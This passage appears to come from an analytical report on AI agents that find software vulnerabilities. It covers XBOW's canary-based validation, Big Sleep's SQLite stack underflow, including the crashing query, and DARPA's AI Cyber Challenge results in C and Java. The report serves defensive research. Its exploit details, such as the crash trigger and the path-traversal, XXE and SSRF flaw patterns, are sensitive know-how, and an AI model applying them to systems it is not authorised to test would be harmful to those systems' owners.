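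Making a validator stricter can cause it to miss real flaws. To confirm that an attack can read files on a server, XBOW could accept a request that returns the standard list of user accounts, or it could require a script that returns the contents of any requested file. Dolan-Gavitt expects more false positives from the first test and more false negatives from the second. For instance, a real flaw that exposes only one directory could fail the second test.

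A secret marker, or canary, is harder to fake. The tester hides a long random string where the attacker should not be able to read it, such as in a file on the server, a database table or a web server on the internal network. If the agent produces the string, it has almost certainly gained access to the hiding place, since nobody could guess the string. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* explains that the test receives only the marker's location and a hash, a kind of fingerprint from which the secret can't practically be recovered. The agent therefore can't copy the answer from its instructions.

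Markers can also confirm some authorization flaws. In the invoice example, a tester could put a random string in the notes on one customer's invoice and challenge the agent to retrieve it while logged in as another customer. XBOW's agent found a real authorization bypass in Redmine, a project management program, after people had planted markers by hand. The oracle doesn't need to understand the application's rules, but whoever places the marker has to know that the second customer isn't supposed to read those notes. If the notes are public, the agent can retrieve the string without exploiting a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt adds that some storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the server, so even a marker in a system file can lead to a false report.

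Such markers can also confirm only flaws that expose information. They can miss a flaw that lets a customer use a discount code twice or delete a stranger's invoice without reading it, because these actions may not reveal a secret.

XBOW's large search of open-source web applications illustrates how the choice of oracle affects the mix of flaws found. XBOW took packaged applications from the public library Docker Hub, planted markers automatically and attacked each application 100 times for each of four goals: reading files or running code, SQL injection (if the application had a database), cross-site scripting, and making the server send requests to internal addresses. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities. About 52% were cross-site scripting, and all but about four of the rest were types such as path traversal, open redirects and remote code execution. These proportions don't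 show how good the agents are at finding authorization flaws compared with other types, because the automatic search did not look for authorization flaws.

XBOW's *Vulnerability classification* lists the oracle it uses for each CWE type. Ordinary code confirms 15 of the 54 types that XBOW reports as vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, command injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting. AI agents confirm the other 39, including business logic errors, incorrect authorization, insecure direct object references (IDORs, the usual name for flaws like the invoice example) and several authentication flaws, such as a missing step in a login procedure. However, ordinary code also confirms missing authorization (CWE-862), and AI agents confirm some forms of injection.

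XBOW also tells customers that its validated findings contain no false positives, but the classification limits this promise to the 15 types that ordinary code confirms and allows for some false positives in the rest.

### Inferring the application's own rules

The usual mechanical test for an IDOR is to compare two accounts, as Barach's scanner does. If one user can fetch another's invoice, that proves the access is possible but not that it is forbidden, since the first user might be an accountant. The oracle needs the application's rule to determine whether the access is forbidden.

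Language models can sometimes work out that rule. Documentation may describe what an accountant is allowed to do, and a developer's test may check that the server refuses a stranger's request. The code can also suggest the rule, for example when nine similar functions check who owns an object and a tenth doesn't. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that models may become able to check their own findings, and notes that Google and OpenAI used self-checking to reach gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

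Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, describes how XBOW built such an oracle for IDORs. In the first version, a model listed arguments for and against each suspected flaw and then decided. This worked better than expected, but the model did not know how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in as an administrator, a manager or an ordinary user, browse normally and record what each role can do. The model compares suspected flaws with these records. Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no figures, and XBOW sells the product.

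An agent that learns the rules from behaviour can mistake a flaw for a rule. If a menu wrongly offers every employee a page of salaries, an agent browsing normally as an employee may record access to salaries as part of the job. The oracle would then reject a real flaw. Documentation or a developer's test could correct the mistake, but many applications have neither for the rule in question. Muñoz recalls a suspected IDOR in a service with no user interface, clear documentation or specification. Becoming reasonably confident about that one finding took about an hour of searching public documents and asking around.

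The method can find real flaws. *Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) reports two previously unknown IDORs that XBOW found in Spree, an open-source system for online shops. The flaws exposed customers' billing and shipping addresses, and one could be exploited without logging in. Spree's developers have since fixed both. But these two successes don't show how many false reports the method produces.

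The best-known evidence that 2026 systems deliver mostly valid findings comes from Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix. The rate for the remaining candidates could be quite different, because the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones.

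This figure is also weak evidence about authorization and logic flaws, because Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for each bug class. Of the 95 CVE records it lists, 65 are labelled as memory errors, three as authentication bypasses and two as broken authorization. If those last two classes also made up about 5% of the reviewed findings, the overall rate could be 94% even if reviewers had rejected every one of them. Claude certainly has found some real flaws of this kind. One of the records is for a critical flaw in the chat server Rocket.Chat that let attackers bypass authentication and gain administrator permissions. But the proportion of Claude's authentication and authorization reports that are valid is unknown.

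The available figures are mostly lower for judgements that a sanitizer can't make. The human reviewer in Duarte and colleagues' study confirmed only 42% of the sampled access-control reports. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes an automated bug-bounty hunter that found 126 vulnerabilities in five months. A second bot, built only to disprove its findings, reduced the share of false positives from 80% to 60%. These figures cover every class of flaw the hunter reported, so they are only indirect evidence about authorization.

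The AI Cyber Challenge offers a small comparison between the two kinds of oracle. The organizers sent the finalists 13 reports from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, and asked whether each report was valid. Eight were, so calling every report valid would have scored 8. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, answered 10 and 9 correctly. Three teams relied mainly on matching the reports to working proofs of vulnerability. Two of these made no mistakes, but Fuzzing Brain answered only seven times and Trail of Bits only once, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that it is absent. The third, Team Atlanta, wrongly matched its proofs to two invalid reports. The teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well judge better.

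Authorization flaws can be hard to find as well as to confirm. A perfect oracle would have removed the false reports from Duarte and colleagues' scaffold, but the scaffold would still have missed the same 11 flaws unless it had also used the oracle to test many more guesses.

The largest reported improvement came from writing down the rules. tl;dr sec describes a system at the design software company Figma in which agents review code changes using a shared policy of 68 precedents. Figma's engineers labelled the false positives from eight weeks of changes by hand, and precision rose from 15% to 80%. This result also covers more than logic and authorization flaws, but it shows that much of the problem can come from the information available to the oracle about the application rather than from the model's ability to read code.

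How much of that knowledge would help elsewhere depends on its form. Figma's precedents are about its own software, so another company would need to write its own. PentesterLab (2026) describes a more general approach from the software company WorkOS, which prompts a model to identify things that should stay connected, such as a user, an organization and a requested object, and to look for a path through the code where one of the connections disappears. The prompt can be used on any web application, but deciding which connections should be preserved still requires knowledge of that application. WorkOS puts much of its effort into validating findings and correcting past mistakes, because human review costs much more than repeated scans.

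## Big Sleep's SQLite finding: what one memory bug can show

In early October 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw that made SQLite write outside a buffer. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. The team described the agent's run in some detail, so readers can see which parts of the work might carry over to another bug class.

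Project Zero and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed Big Sleep from Naptime, a framework in which a language model uses software tools to research vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google presented Naptime in June 2024. Naptime had beaten the best earlier results on CyberSecEval2, a set of security tests from Meta.

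### How the agent found the bug

The team used variant analysis, which means starting from a known bug and looking for similar bugs elsewhere in the code. Attackers often exploit variants of bugs that developers have already patched. The team also thought this task suited language models better than an open-ended search, because it starts with a concrete theory about what might be wrong.

For SQLite, the team collected recent changes to the code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent a change and the developer's description of it, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current version.

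The successful run used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its starting point was a large change to the way SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, whose rows come from program code rather than from storage. The agent suspected a mistake in two of the planning functions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the source code for built-in virtual tables, chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers, and wrote queries for it. This one crashes the program:

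```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The crash occurred in a third function, `seriesBestIndex`, rather than in either of the suspected ones. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 and uses −1 for ROWID, the built-in row number. The function subtracts 1 from the column number, and the result should be 0, 1 or 2. For a condition on ROWID the result is −2, so the function writes two places before the start of an array. The array is on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables, so this bug is called a stack buffer underflow. In the team's tests on a release build, the write damaged a pointer that the function uses soon afterwards, which probably makes the flaw exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

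The agent was running a debug version of SQLite, in which assertions are active. An assertion is a developer's check that something is true at a given point in the program. One assertion required the number to be 0, 1 or 2, so a value of −2 stopped the program immediately. The agent had been vague about what it was trying to trigger, but after the program stopped, it explained the cause accurately.

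So the agent could find a bug without a correct hypothesis, as long as its query came close to some flaw and triggered a visible failure. An accidental find like this would be much harder to notice with an authorization flaw, which triggers no such failure. In principle, a developer could write an assertion that an invoice belongs to the visitor, but in a web application that assertion would amount to the missing check.

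### Fuzzing for the same bug

SecurityWeek's headline is accurate, but fuzzing missed the bug largely because of how the fuzzers were configured. SQLite's developers and OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed the program for years, so Project Zero asked why they had not found such a simple crash. The OSS-Fuzz harness did not include `generate_series`. Another harness contained an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that did not have the bug. A third setup covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it. The bug was also recent, so the earlier years of fuzzing could not have found it.

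The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a widely used fuzzer that works much like LLVM's. The team followed the instructions in SQLite's documentation, fuzzed the same command-line program that the agent used, and checked that the sample inputs contained `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL did not find the bug in 150 CPU-hours, about six days on one processor core. The team also tried making the task easier, for example by adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms. It concluded that AFL could find the bug quickly only if the samples already included something very close to the crashing query.

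Code coverage was a poor guide here, unlike in the earlier "HI!" example, where each correct character led the fuzzer to new code. A query can use `generate_series`, or mention ROWID on some other table, without AFL rewarding it as progress toward the crash. AFL also changes its inputs largely without following SQL grammar, so SQLite's parser rejects most of the results.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent did something this fuzzing set-up could not. The agent read the source, worked out why a test had failed and wrote a valid query for a different table.

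AFL's failure to find the bug does not show that every fuzzer would fail. A fuzzer built to generate valid SQL would waste far fewer attempts, and the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. A different configuration might also have helped. An article in The Hacker News (2024) on Google's AI-assisted fuzzing quotes the general point that different flags and configurations can expose different bugs. The two methods' budgets also can't be compared, because Project Zero did not publish the agent's computing time. They also had different starting information, since the agent was given a relevant code change and AFL was given words that the team knew to be in the answer.

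### From one bug to a general claim

A reader who takes the SQLite finding as evidence of general skill is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The bug was real.
2. The agent found it without being shown it.
3. Therefore the agent can find bugs like it.
4. Therefore the agent can find bugs of other classes.

There is little reason to doubt that the bug was real, since the crash is reproducible and the developers fixed its cause. Only its exploitability is somewhat uncertain, because it depends on the compiler and its settings.

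The agent also found the bug without being shown it. Nobody had reported the flaw, so the model could not have memorized a description of it. But people chose SQLite, filtered the changes, prepared the debug version and supplied the change that led the agent to virtual tables. In their survey, Lbath and colleagues rate autonomy from A0 to A5 and place the first agents of 2024, including Big Sleep, at A3. At that level, an agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck.

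It is hard to say how much the code change helped Big Sleep find the bug. The bug was only loosely related to the change, which the team says is common when people do variant analysis, but the change concerned virtual tables and the bug was in the code for one. Project Zero did not report a comparison with runs given no code change or an unrelated one, which would have measured how much the change helped.

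The agent can find bugs like this one in the sense that it did so once. How often it can do so is unknown, because Project Zero did not report how many changes it tried or how many runs it made. The announcement is consistent with very different success rates. One success in 10 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%, while one in 1,000 would give about 0.003% to 0.6%.

Bugs like this one are also a narrow category. SQLite is a famous open-source program, and the team said the agent seemed to know a lot more about it than they did. In some runs, the model used `generate_series` immediately, without searching for a suitable table. It might not know a company's private billing system as well. SQLite is also easy to test, since the agent could run it from the command line, needed no accounts and could trigger the flaw with one line of text. Big Sleep's team chose SQLite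 partly because another team had already found a less serious bug in it during the 2024 AI Cyber Challenge semifinal.

The SQLite finding does not support the claim about other bug classes, because the team did not test the agent on authentication, authorization or logic flaws. According to IT Brew's *Google's Big Sleep AI agent finds a zero day* (2024), Mark Brand and his colleagues trained the agent to explore how to run a program so as to trigger memory-safety weaknesses. There is one known success on memory bugs, from an unknown number of attempts, and there are no known attempts on authorization flaws.

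The finding could still be indirect evidence about other classes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is good at finding authorization flaws. Suppose also that a system with this skill would have a 60% chance of finding a memory bug like the one in SQLite, and a system without it would have a 50% chance. After the finding, the probability that the system is good at authorization flaws is

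(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 34%.

The increase is small because 60% is close to 50%. Ordinary fuzzers regularly find memory bugs despite having no skill at authorization. The finding would matter much more if systems without that skill rarely found such bugs.

The failed attempt to find the bug by fuzzing with AFL makes it more likely that the agent's reading of the code helped. If AFL had found the bug in ten minutes, the agent might have done little more than try queries until one crashed. Code reading is useful for every bug class, so AFL's failure makes some transfer more plausible. The SQLite case did not require the agent to infer an application's rules or confirm that somebody had broken one, so it isn't evidence that the agent can do either.

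### The record since 2024

Big Sleep has since found many more flaws, so the claim that it can find memory bugs no longer depends on one example. In July 2025, Google announced that the agent had found CVE-2025-6965, another memory-corruption flaw in SQLite. Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI* gives the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10 and credits the agent with preventing potential attacks. However, threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing) had narrowed the search. Looking for a flaw that attackers are thought to know about is easier than searching a program that may have no serious flaws left. The case is therefore good evidence that the agent is useful to defenders, but weaker evidence of what it can find unaided.

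In August 2025, Google announced the agent's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the affected programs included a graphics engine, an image converter, a multimedia framework, printer filters, a JavaScript engine, an XML transformer and the database Redis. Most of these process complicated files or code, and fuzzers test such programs well. Redis is a partial exception because it is a server that keeps state and can require a password. None of the programs named is a web application.

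The multimedia framework was FFmpeg, where fuzzers were still finding bugs. In *fuzzer and security issues*, an August 2025 message to FFmpeg's developers, Michael counted 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz and mentioned Big Sleep as a new source of reports. One of Big Sleep's later findings in FFmpeg was a bug in the decoder for a LucasArts video format. The open-source news site It's FOSS reports that the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a game from 1995. A count of findings gives that bug the same weight as one in code that millions of people run.

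A flaw that Big Sleep found in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, comes closest to another bug class. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-10892, which is in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Maglev stores the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, so it can count to 65,535 at most. A JavaScript function with 65,534 local variables, plus two fixed entries, exceeds that limit, and Maglev silently drops the extra bits. Park and Yun call this a logic bug because the mistake is not itself a bad memory access. But it is an arithmetic error inside a compiler, and the danger is that later code will use the wrong number to access memory. That makes it quite different from a flaw in an application's business rules, such as a shop accepting a discount code twice.

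The same flaw also shows how uneven success can be within one kind of bug. Another V8 compiler, Turboshaft, stored a similar count in 16 bits. Park and Yun gave their agent, AFuzz, the Maglev bug as a starting point, and it found the Turboshaft bug, now CVE-2026-2649. The trigger was a WebAssembly program with two tables of 33,000 branches each, which looks nothing like the JavaScript trigger for the Maglev bug. Big Sleep had found the Maglev bug, but as far as Park and Yun know, nobody had found the Turboshaft one before AFuzz did. It is unclear whether Big Sleep ever looked for it.

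Unlike Project Zero, Park and Yun report how much they searched. AFuzz worked through about 750 past bugs in roughly a month and found 40 bugs in V8 (including three duplicates), about one for every 19 past bugs. Only four earned bounties as vulnerabilities, or about one for every 190. Starting from V8's past bugs, AFuzz also found 19 bugs, including one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore. This is evidence of transfer between code bases, but all three are the same type of program.

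The table classifies the Big Sleep findings for which the type of software is known.

| Finding | Software type | Bug class | What narrowed the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, October 2024 | C database library | Memory-safety | A recent code change |
| SQLite, CVE-2025-6965 | C database library | Memory-safety | Threat intelligence |
| V8, CVE-2025-10892 | JavaScript engine | Arithmetic error that endangers memory | Undisclosed |
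| First batch of 20, August 2025 | Mostly media, document and code processors | Withheld at the announcement | Undisclosed |

Google's public tracker lists far more of Big Sleep's findings. Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US standards agency NIST, counted 87 reported flaws on it at the end of October 2026, and 82 of them (94%) had fixes. Of the flaws that Project Zero's human researchers reported between 2019 and 2021, 93% had fixes. These are good results, but the 94% doesn't measure the agent's accuracy on its own, because people verify each flaw after the agent finds and reproduces it, as Çelebi (2025) explains in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*. The tracker therefore omits any findings they rejected. It also omits the flaws that the agent missed, which nobody can count.

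Lbath and colleagues do not break down the 87 flaws by bug class. Even a complete breakdown would not measure transfer unless Google also disclosed how much of the search targeted each class. If 95% of the runs looked for memory bugs, then 95% of the bugs in the tracker could be memory bugs even if the system were equally good at finding other kinds.

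## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: C against Java

The AI Cyber Challenge largely avoids the problem of uncounted misses because its organizers planted a known number of flaws in C and Java projects and gave every system the same projects. This makes it possible to calculate the share of flaws the systems found in each language. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws, which helps separate what the AI systems added from what a fuzzer could have found alone.

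### The 2025 final

Forty-two teams entered the contest, and seven reached the final. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its winning system, the final had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round, with tasks based on projects from OSS-Fuzz. In the scored round, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

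In 16 of the scored tasks, called full scans, a system had to search a whole code base. In the other 32, called delta scans, it received a code base and a change to it, and had to find flaws the change had introduced or exposed. Every scored task came with at least one harness, so the systems did not have to write their own code to feed input to the software.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". The same rule applied to real flaws that the organizers had not planted. In Java, an alarm from a hook on a dangerous function could count as a crash, so path traversal and similar flaws could qualify.

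A proof of vulnerability (PoV) earned two points if a system submitted it immediately and one point at the deadline. A patch earned three to six points. Systems could also earn up to one point for judging a static analysis report, and up to seven for correctly linking the PoV, patch and report for one flaw, with a penalty of up to seven for linking them wrongly. The organizers then reduced each total according to the share *r* of submissions that were correct. Zhang and colleagues give the reduction as 6% when *r* is 50% and 13% when it is 40%, which fits a multiplier of

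1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

A system could therefore make a fair number of wrong submissions at little cost.

The final standings mostly reflect repair rather than discovery. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, of which only 79.6 came from PoVs. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest PoV score, 70.1, but finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. The PoV scores are therefore the relevant ones for comparing bug-finding skill, and they are roughly proportional to the number of flaws each team found. Team Atlanta's 43 correct PoVs earned an average of 1.85 points each, while Theori, with the lowest average among the six highest-scoring teams, earned about 1.6.

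### How many flaws there were

Published counts of the planted flaws differ. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides presented by contest manager Carney, gave the first official figures. The systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later reviewed the list and reduced the total to 63. With the same 54 found and 43 patched, the rates rose to 86% and 68%, which now appear in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That article describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 found.

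Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws, all in tasks with harnesses. The contest's five other tasks had no harnesses and did not affect the scores. The seven flaws that DARPA removed may have belonged to those five tasks, but DARPA gave no reason for the removal in its correction.

The counts of real flaws differ too. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organizers' database, count 25 distinct ones in ten projects. They do not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that they had more time to sort crashes by underlying cause.

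### What fuzzing found and what it missed

To learn which planted flaws needed more than fuzzing, Zhang and colleagues ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel on each harness that led to a planted flaw. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, ran the test three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The test used 8,906 CPU-hours in total. The table compares the results with those of the seven AI systems.

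| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 |
| Found by parallel fuzzing | 30 (75%) | 4 (17%) |
| Missed by parallel fuzzing | 10 | 19 |
| Missed by fuzzing but found by at least one AI system | 8 of 10 (80%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |

Fuzzing transferred poorly from C to Java. It found three-quarters of the C flaws but only about a sixth of the Java ones. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons. The Java inputs had to satisfy more complicated rules, such as those of XML. Many of the Java flaws made a program run forever or exhaust its memory, which fuzzers handle badly. And the sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java projects were of lower quality.

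By contrast, the AI systems' combined success rate on the flaws that fuzzing had missed was about the same in both languages, even though most of the C flaws were memory errors and the Java flaws were not. If the language models had only been good at finding memory errors in C, the Java rate should have been much lower. This suggests that some skill transfers between the two languages and between the kinds of flaw typical of each.

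The examples suggest that the models helped by constructing inputs that could reach the flaws. One flaw in curl, a C program for transferring data, required an input made of fields with correct labels and lengths. A Java flaw required a valid PDF file with an XML form inside it. In both cases, a system could work out the format from the source code and write a valid input. To reach other flaws, an input had to match a regular expression, contain compressed data or satisfy an arithmetic condition. A fuzzer gets little feedback on how close it is to meeting such requirements, whereas a model can read them in the code and construct an input that meets them.

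Fuzzing and the AI systems all missed two C flaws, both in curl. One required reversing a series of bit operations and the other required AES encryption, and the models made errors along the way. The Java failures that Zhang and colleagues discuss had a different cause. One harness for PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, could reach six flaws that caused endless loops or exhausted memory. Once a fuzzer had triggered an easy one, it kept triggering it and did not reach the others. The crash reports also looked nearly identical, so the systems tended to discard separate flaws as duplicates. If the five Java flaws that every system missed were all among these six, the AI systems together found every other Java flaw that fuzzing had missed.

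If the systems found 54 flaws, and 22 of them were beyond fuzzing, then the other 32 were among the 34 that fuzzing could find. Depending on whether the two they missed were in C or Java, the systems found 36 to 38 of the 40 flaws in C overall (90–95%) and 16 to 18 of the 23 in Java (70–78%). DARPA calls the success rates in the two languages "similar", which is roughly fair, but C was probably somewhat easier.

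### Why the rates overstate the case for transfer

The flaws that fuzzing missed were probably harder in C than in Java. In C, fuzzing found the easiest three-quarters and left a small group that was difficult even for a method well suited to the language. In Java it found very few, so the remaining 19 probably included some that were easy for anyone who read the code. A success rate of about 75% on each group therefore doesn't imply equal skill in both languages.

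The baseline's 75% is also partly a result of the contest's design. Three of the C projects, Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd, contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, and the organizers deliberately made most of those easy to fuzz so that they could test repair and the handling of duplicates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run or better sample inputs might have found more flaws in either language.

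The numbers are small as well. If the systems had found one fewer of the ten C flaws, the C rate would have been 70%, below the Java rate. The 63 flaws also provide less evidence than 63 independent flaws would, because the five in shadowsocks were the same buffer overflow repeated on different lines of one function, and the six in the PDFBox harness interfered with each other.

Pooling the teams' results gives higher rates than any single system's. If six systems each independently found 30% of a set of flaws, together they would find about 88% of it. Excluding Lacrosse, which crashed early, individual systems found between 7 and 16 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Pooling can also hide specialization, since one team might have found most of the C flaws and another most of the Java ones.

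Still, the best system can't have specialized entirely in one language. The pooled total included only eight C flaws and 14 Java flaws, so a system that found 16 must have found at least two in C and at least eight in Java. Trail of Bits also won an award for scoring on 20 different CWE types, according to Carney. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system made over 100,000 requests to language models and cost relatively little to run, at $181 per point.

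The scores show similar breadth across C and Java if the threshold is modest. The 40 planted C flaws were worth at most 80 PoV points, and the 23 planted Java flaws at most 46. Excluding real flaws, which could also score, the six systems that kept running for at least the first few phases earned between 28% and 66% of the available points in C and between 36% and 69% in Java.

A more serious limit is that 15 of the 22 flaws beyond fuzzing were in delta-scan tasks, and only seven were in full scans. The changes containing planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, in code bases of up to 4.9 million lines. Linking a flaw to a few hundred changed lines greatly narrows the search. Big Sleep had the same kind of help in SQLite. The contest is therefore much stronger evidence that the systems could understand and trigger a flaw in both languages than that they could find one in a large code base.

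### What the teams built for each language

The systems used the same language models for C and Java, and much of the work around the models was also the same. Six teams had models generate test inputs, usually by writing Python scripts that produced them. Five teams had an agent that tried to write a PoV directly, and three of those teams split the agent's work into two steps, first getting the program to reach the suspect code and then triggering the flaw. These methods depend little on the programming language.

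But the teams also built separate parts for each language, as the table shows.

| Part of the system | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Additional fuzzers | Team Atlanta, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse added them | Only Team Atlanta added one |
| Choosing a target | Teams looked for memory errors with general analysis tools | Teams aimed inputs at dangerous functions, such as those that open files |
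| Raising an alarm | Teams mostly used standard sanitizers | Team Atlanta and Shellphish modified the sanitizers to give the fuzzer better guidance |
| Calculating an input that takes a chosen branch | Team Atlanta adapted an existing tool, SymCC | Team Atlanta wrote its own tool |
| Isolating code that leads to a target | 42-b3yond-6ug used LLVM | 42-b3yond-6ug used WALA, a separate analysis library |

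The 14 Java flaws beyond fuzzing are therefore not evidence of how a system built only for C would do on Java code. Testing that would require removing a system's Java parts and running it again, and Zhang and colleagues did not do experiments of this kind. They consider the language models the most likely reason that the systems beat fuzzing. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain combined fairly basic fuzzing with models, and all three found several flaws that the fuzzing baseline missed. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug had fuzzers that steered toward chosen parts of the code, but other teams' systems also found every flaw that these two found in the delta scans.

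The semifinal in August 2024, a year before the final, used real projects such as the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and Jenkins, a Java program that automates software builds. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), systems had to trigger a planted flaw, identify the change that had introduced it and repair it. Carney's slides report that the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. DARPA counts 11 of the patches in C and four in Java. The systems also found one real flaw in C and none in Java.

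DARPA says the semifinal systems were most successful in C, whereas in the final, results in C and Java were about even. Between the two rounds, the teams had a year to write Java tools, newer models became available, the organizers dropped a cramped testing environment, and the planted flaws changed. Any of these could have helped Java catch up. The semifinal also credited a patch only if the same system had already proved the flaw, so a system that was poor at triggering Java flaws would have lost patch points too. The improvement shows that weak results in Java weren't permanent, but it can't be attributed to practice on C.

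### Did the ranking in C predict the ranking in Java?

The earlier test of the prediction claim used Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, one subtracts each team's Java rank from its C rank and squares the difference, *d*. With *n* teams and no ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The table gives the ranks, along with two features of each system that may help explain them.

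| Team | C rank | Java rank | *d*² | Added its own C fuzzers | Spending on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes | $29,400 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 2 | 5 | 9 | Yes | $1,100 |
| Shellphish | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yes | $2,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 4 | 4 | 0 | No | $21,100 |
| Theori | 5 | 1 | 16 | No | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 6 | 2 | 16 | No | $12,200 |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 7 | 0 | Yes | $600 |

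The squared differences add up to 54, so ρ = 1 − 324/336, or about 0.04. Without Lacrosse, the sum is still 54 but *n* is 6, so ρ = 1 − 324/210, or about −0.54. Pearson's coefficient, which uses the scores rather than the ranks, is about 0.53 for all seven teams and −0.30 without Lacrosse. Lacrosse changes the results this much because it scored 1.5 points in C and none in Java, far below everyone else. Its main scheduling computer ran out of memory early in the contest, and its later output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. The figures without Lacrosse are more useful because its scores reflect the computer's failure rather than skill at finding bugs.

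A coefficient of −0.54 for six teams is weak evidence of a real negative relationship. If the two rankings were unrelated, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 30% of the time.

The pattern could still have a cause. Apart from Lacrosse, the three teams that added their own C fuzzers took the top three places in C. In Java, the four teams that spent more than $11,000 on language models finished ahead of the two that spent less than $3,000. The clearest example is 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied on fuzzing, used models mainly to generate starting inputs, and came second in C and fifth in Java. This fits the baseline results, where fuzzing could find most of the C flaws but few of the Java ones. C scores may therefore have depended largely on fuzzing, and Java scores more on the use of models.

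If that explanation is right, a high score on memory bugs that fuzzers can find is a poor predictor of performance on other classes, because a system can achieve it with components that help little elsewhere. Performance on the ten C flaws that fuzzing missed might predict Java performance better. But the explanation is based on only six teams, and spending on models is an imperfect measure of how much a system used them to find bugs, because models also wrote the patches and a system that stopped working spent nothing more. Shellphish spent little partly because it had set its model budget incorrectly.

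Crashes and outages make the rankings even less reliable. Trail of Bits' system, like Theori's, largely stopped scoring partway through the seven phases, in its case after the third. A Wireshark task in that phase probably caused both problems, because its 47 harnesses needed about a terabyte of disk space. Like Theori, Trail of Bits therefore probably lost more points in C than in Java.

Rough but plausible corrections for Theori's outage and Team Atlanta's failure on the Java library POI turn the moderate negative correlation into a weak positive one. Other systems found at least three of the seven POI flaws. If Team Atlanta had also found those three and earned its usual 1.85 points for each, it would have ranked first in Java, and the coefficient for the six teams would have risen from −0.54 to −0.03. If Theori had also found about six more of the later C flaws, it would have ranked third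 in C, and the coefficient would have been 0.31.

By contrast, the seven teams' rankings by patch points were almost the same in both languages, with a coefficient of 0.96. The only difference was that Trail of Bits and Theori swapped second and third place. Repair may carry over between languages better than discovery does, since a patching agent starts from a crash report and the nearby code in either language. But failures that affected a whole system could also have produced this agreement. For example, 42-b3yond-6ug's submission bug lowered its patch score in both C and Java.

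### The Java flaws and their relatives on the web

The Java half of the contest comes closest to web security because several of its flaw types also occur on websites. The table sorts the main ones. The counts are minimums because they include only the flaws whose workings Zhang and colleagues describe.

| Type of Java flaw | Planted flaws | What a malicious input does |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | At least 3, in Commons Compress | An archive writes or reads a file outside the intended folder |
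| XML external entities (XXE) | At least 2, in PDFBox | XML inside a PDF makes the parser fetch a file or web address |
| Server-side request forgery | At least 1, in POI | A spreadsheet makes the program send a request to an address the attacker chose |
| Command injection | At least 1 | The input controls a command that the program runs |
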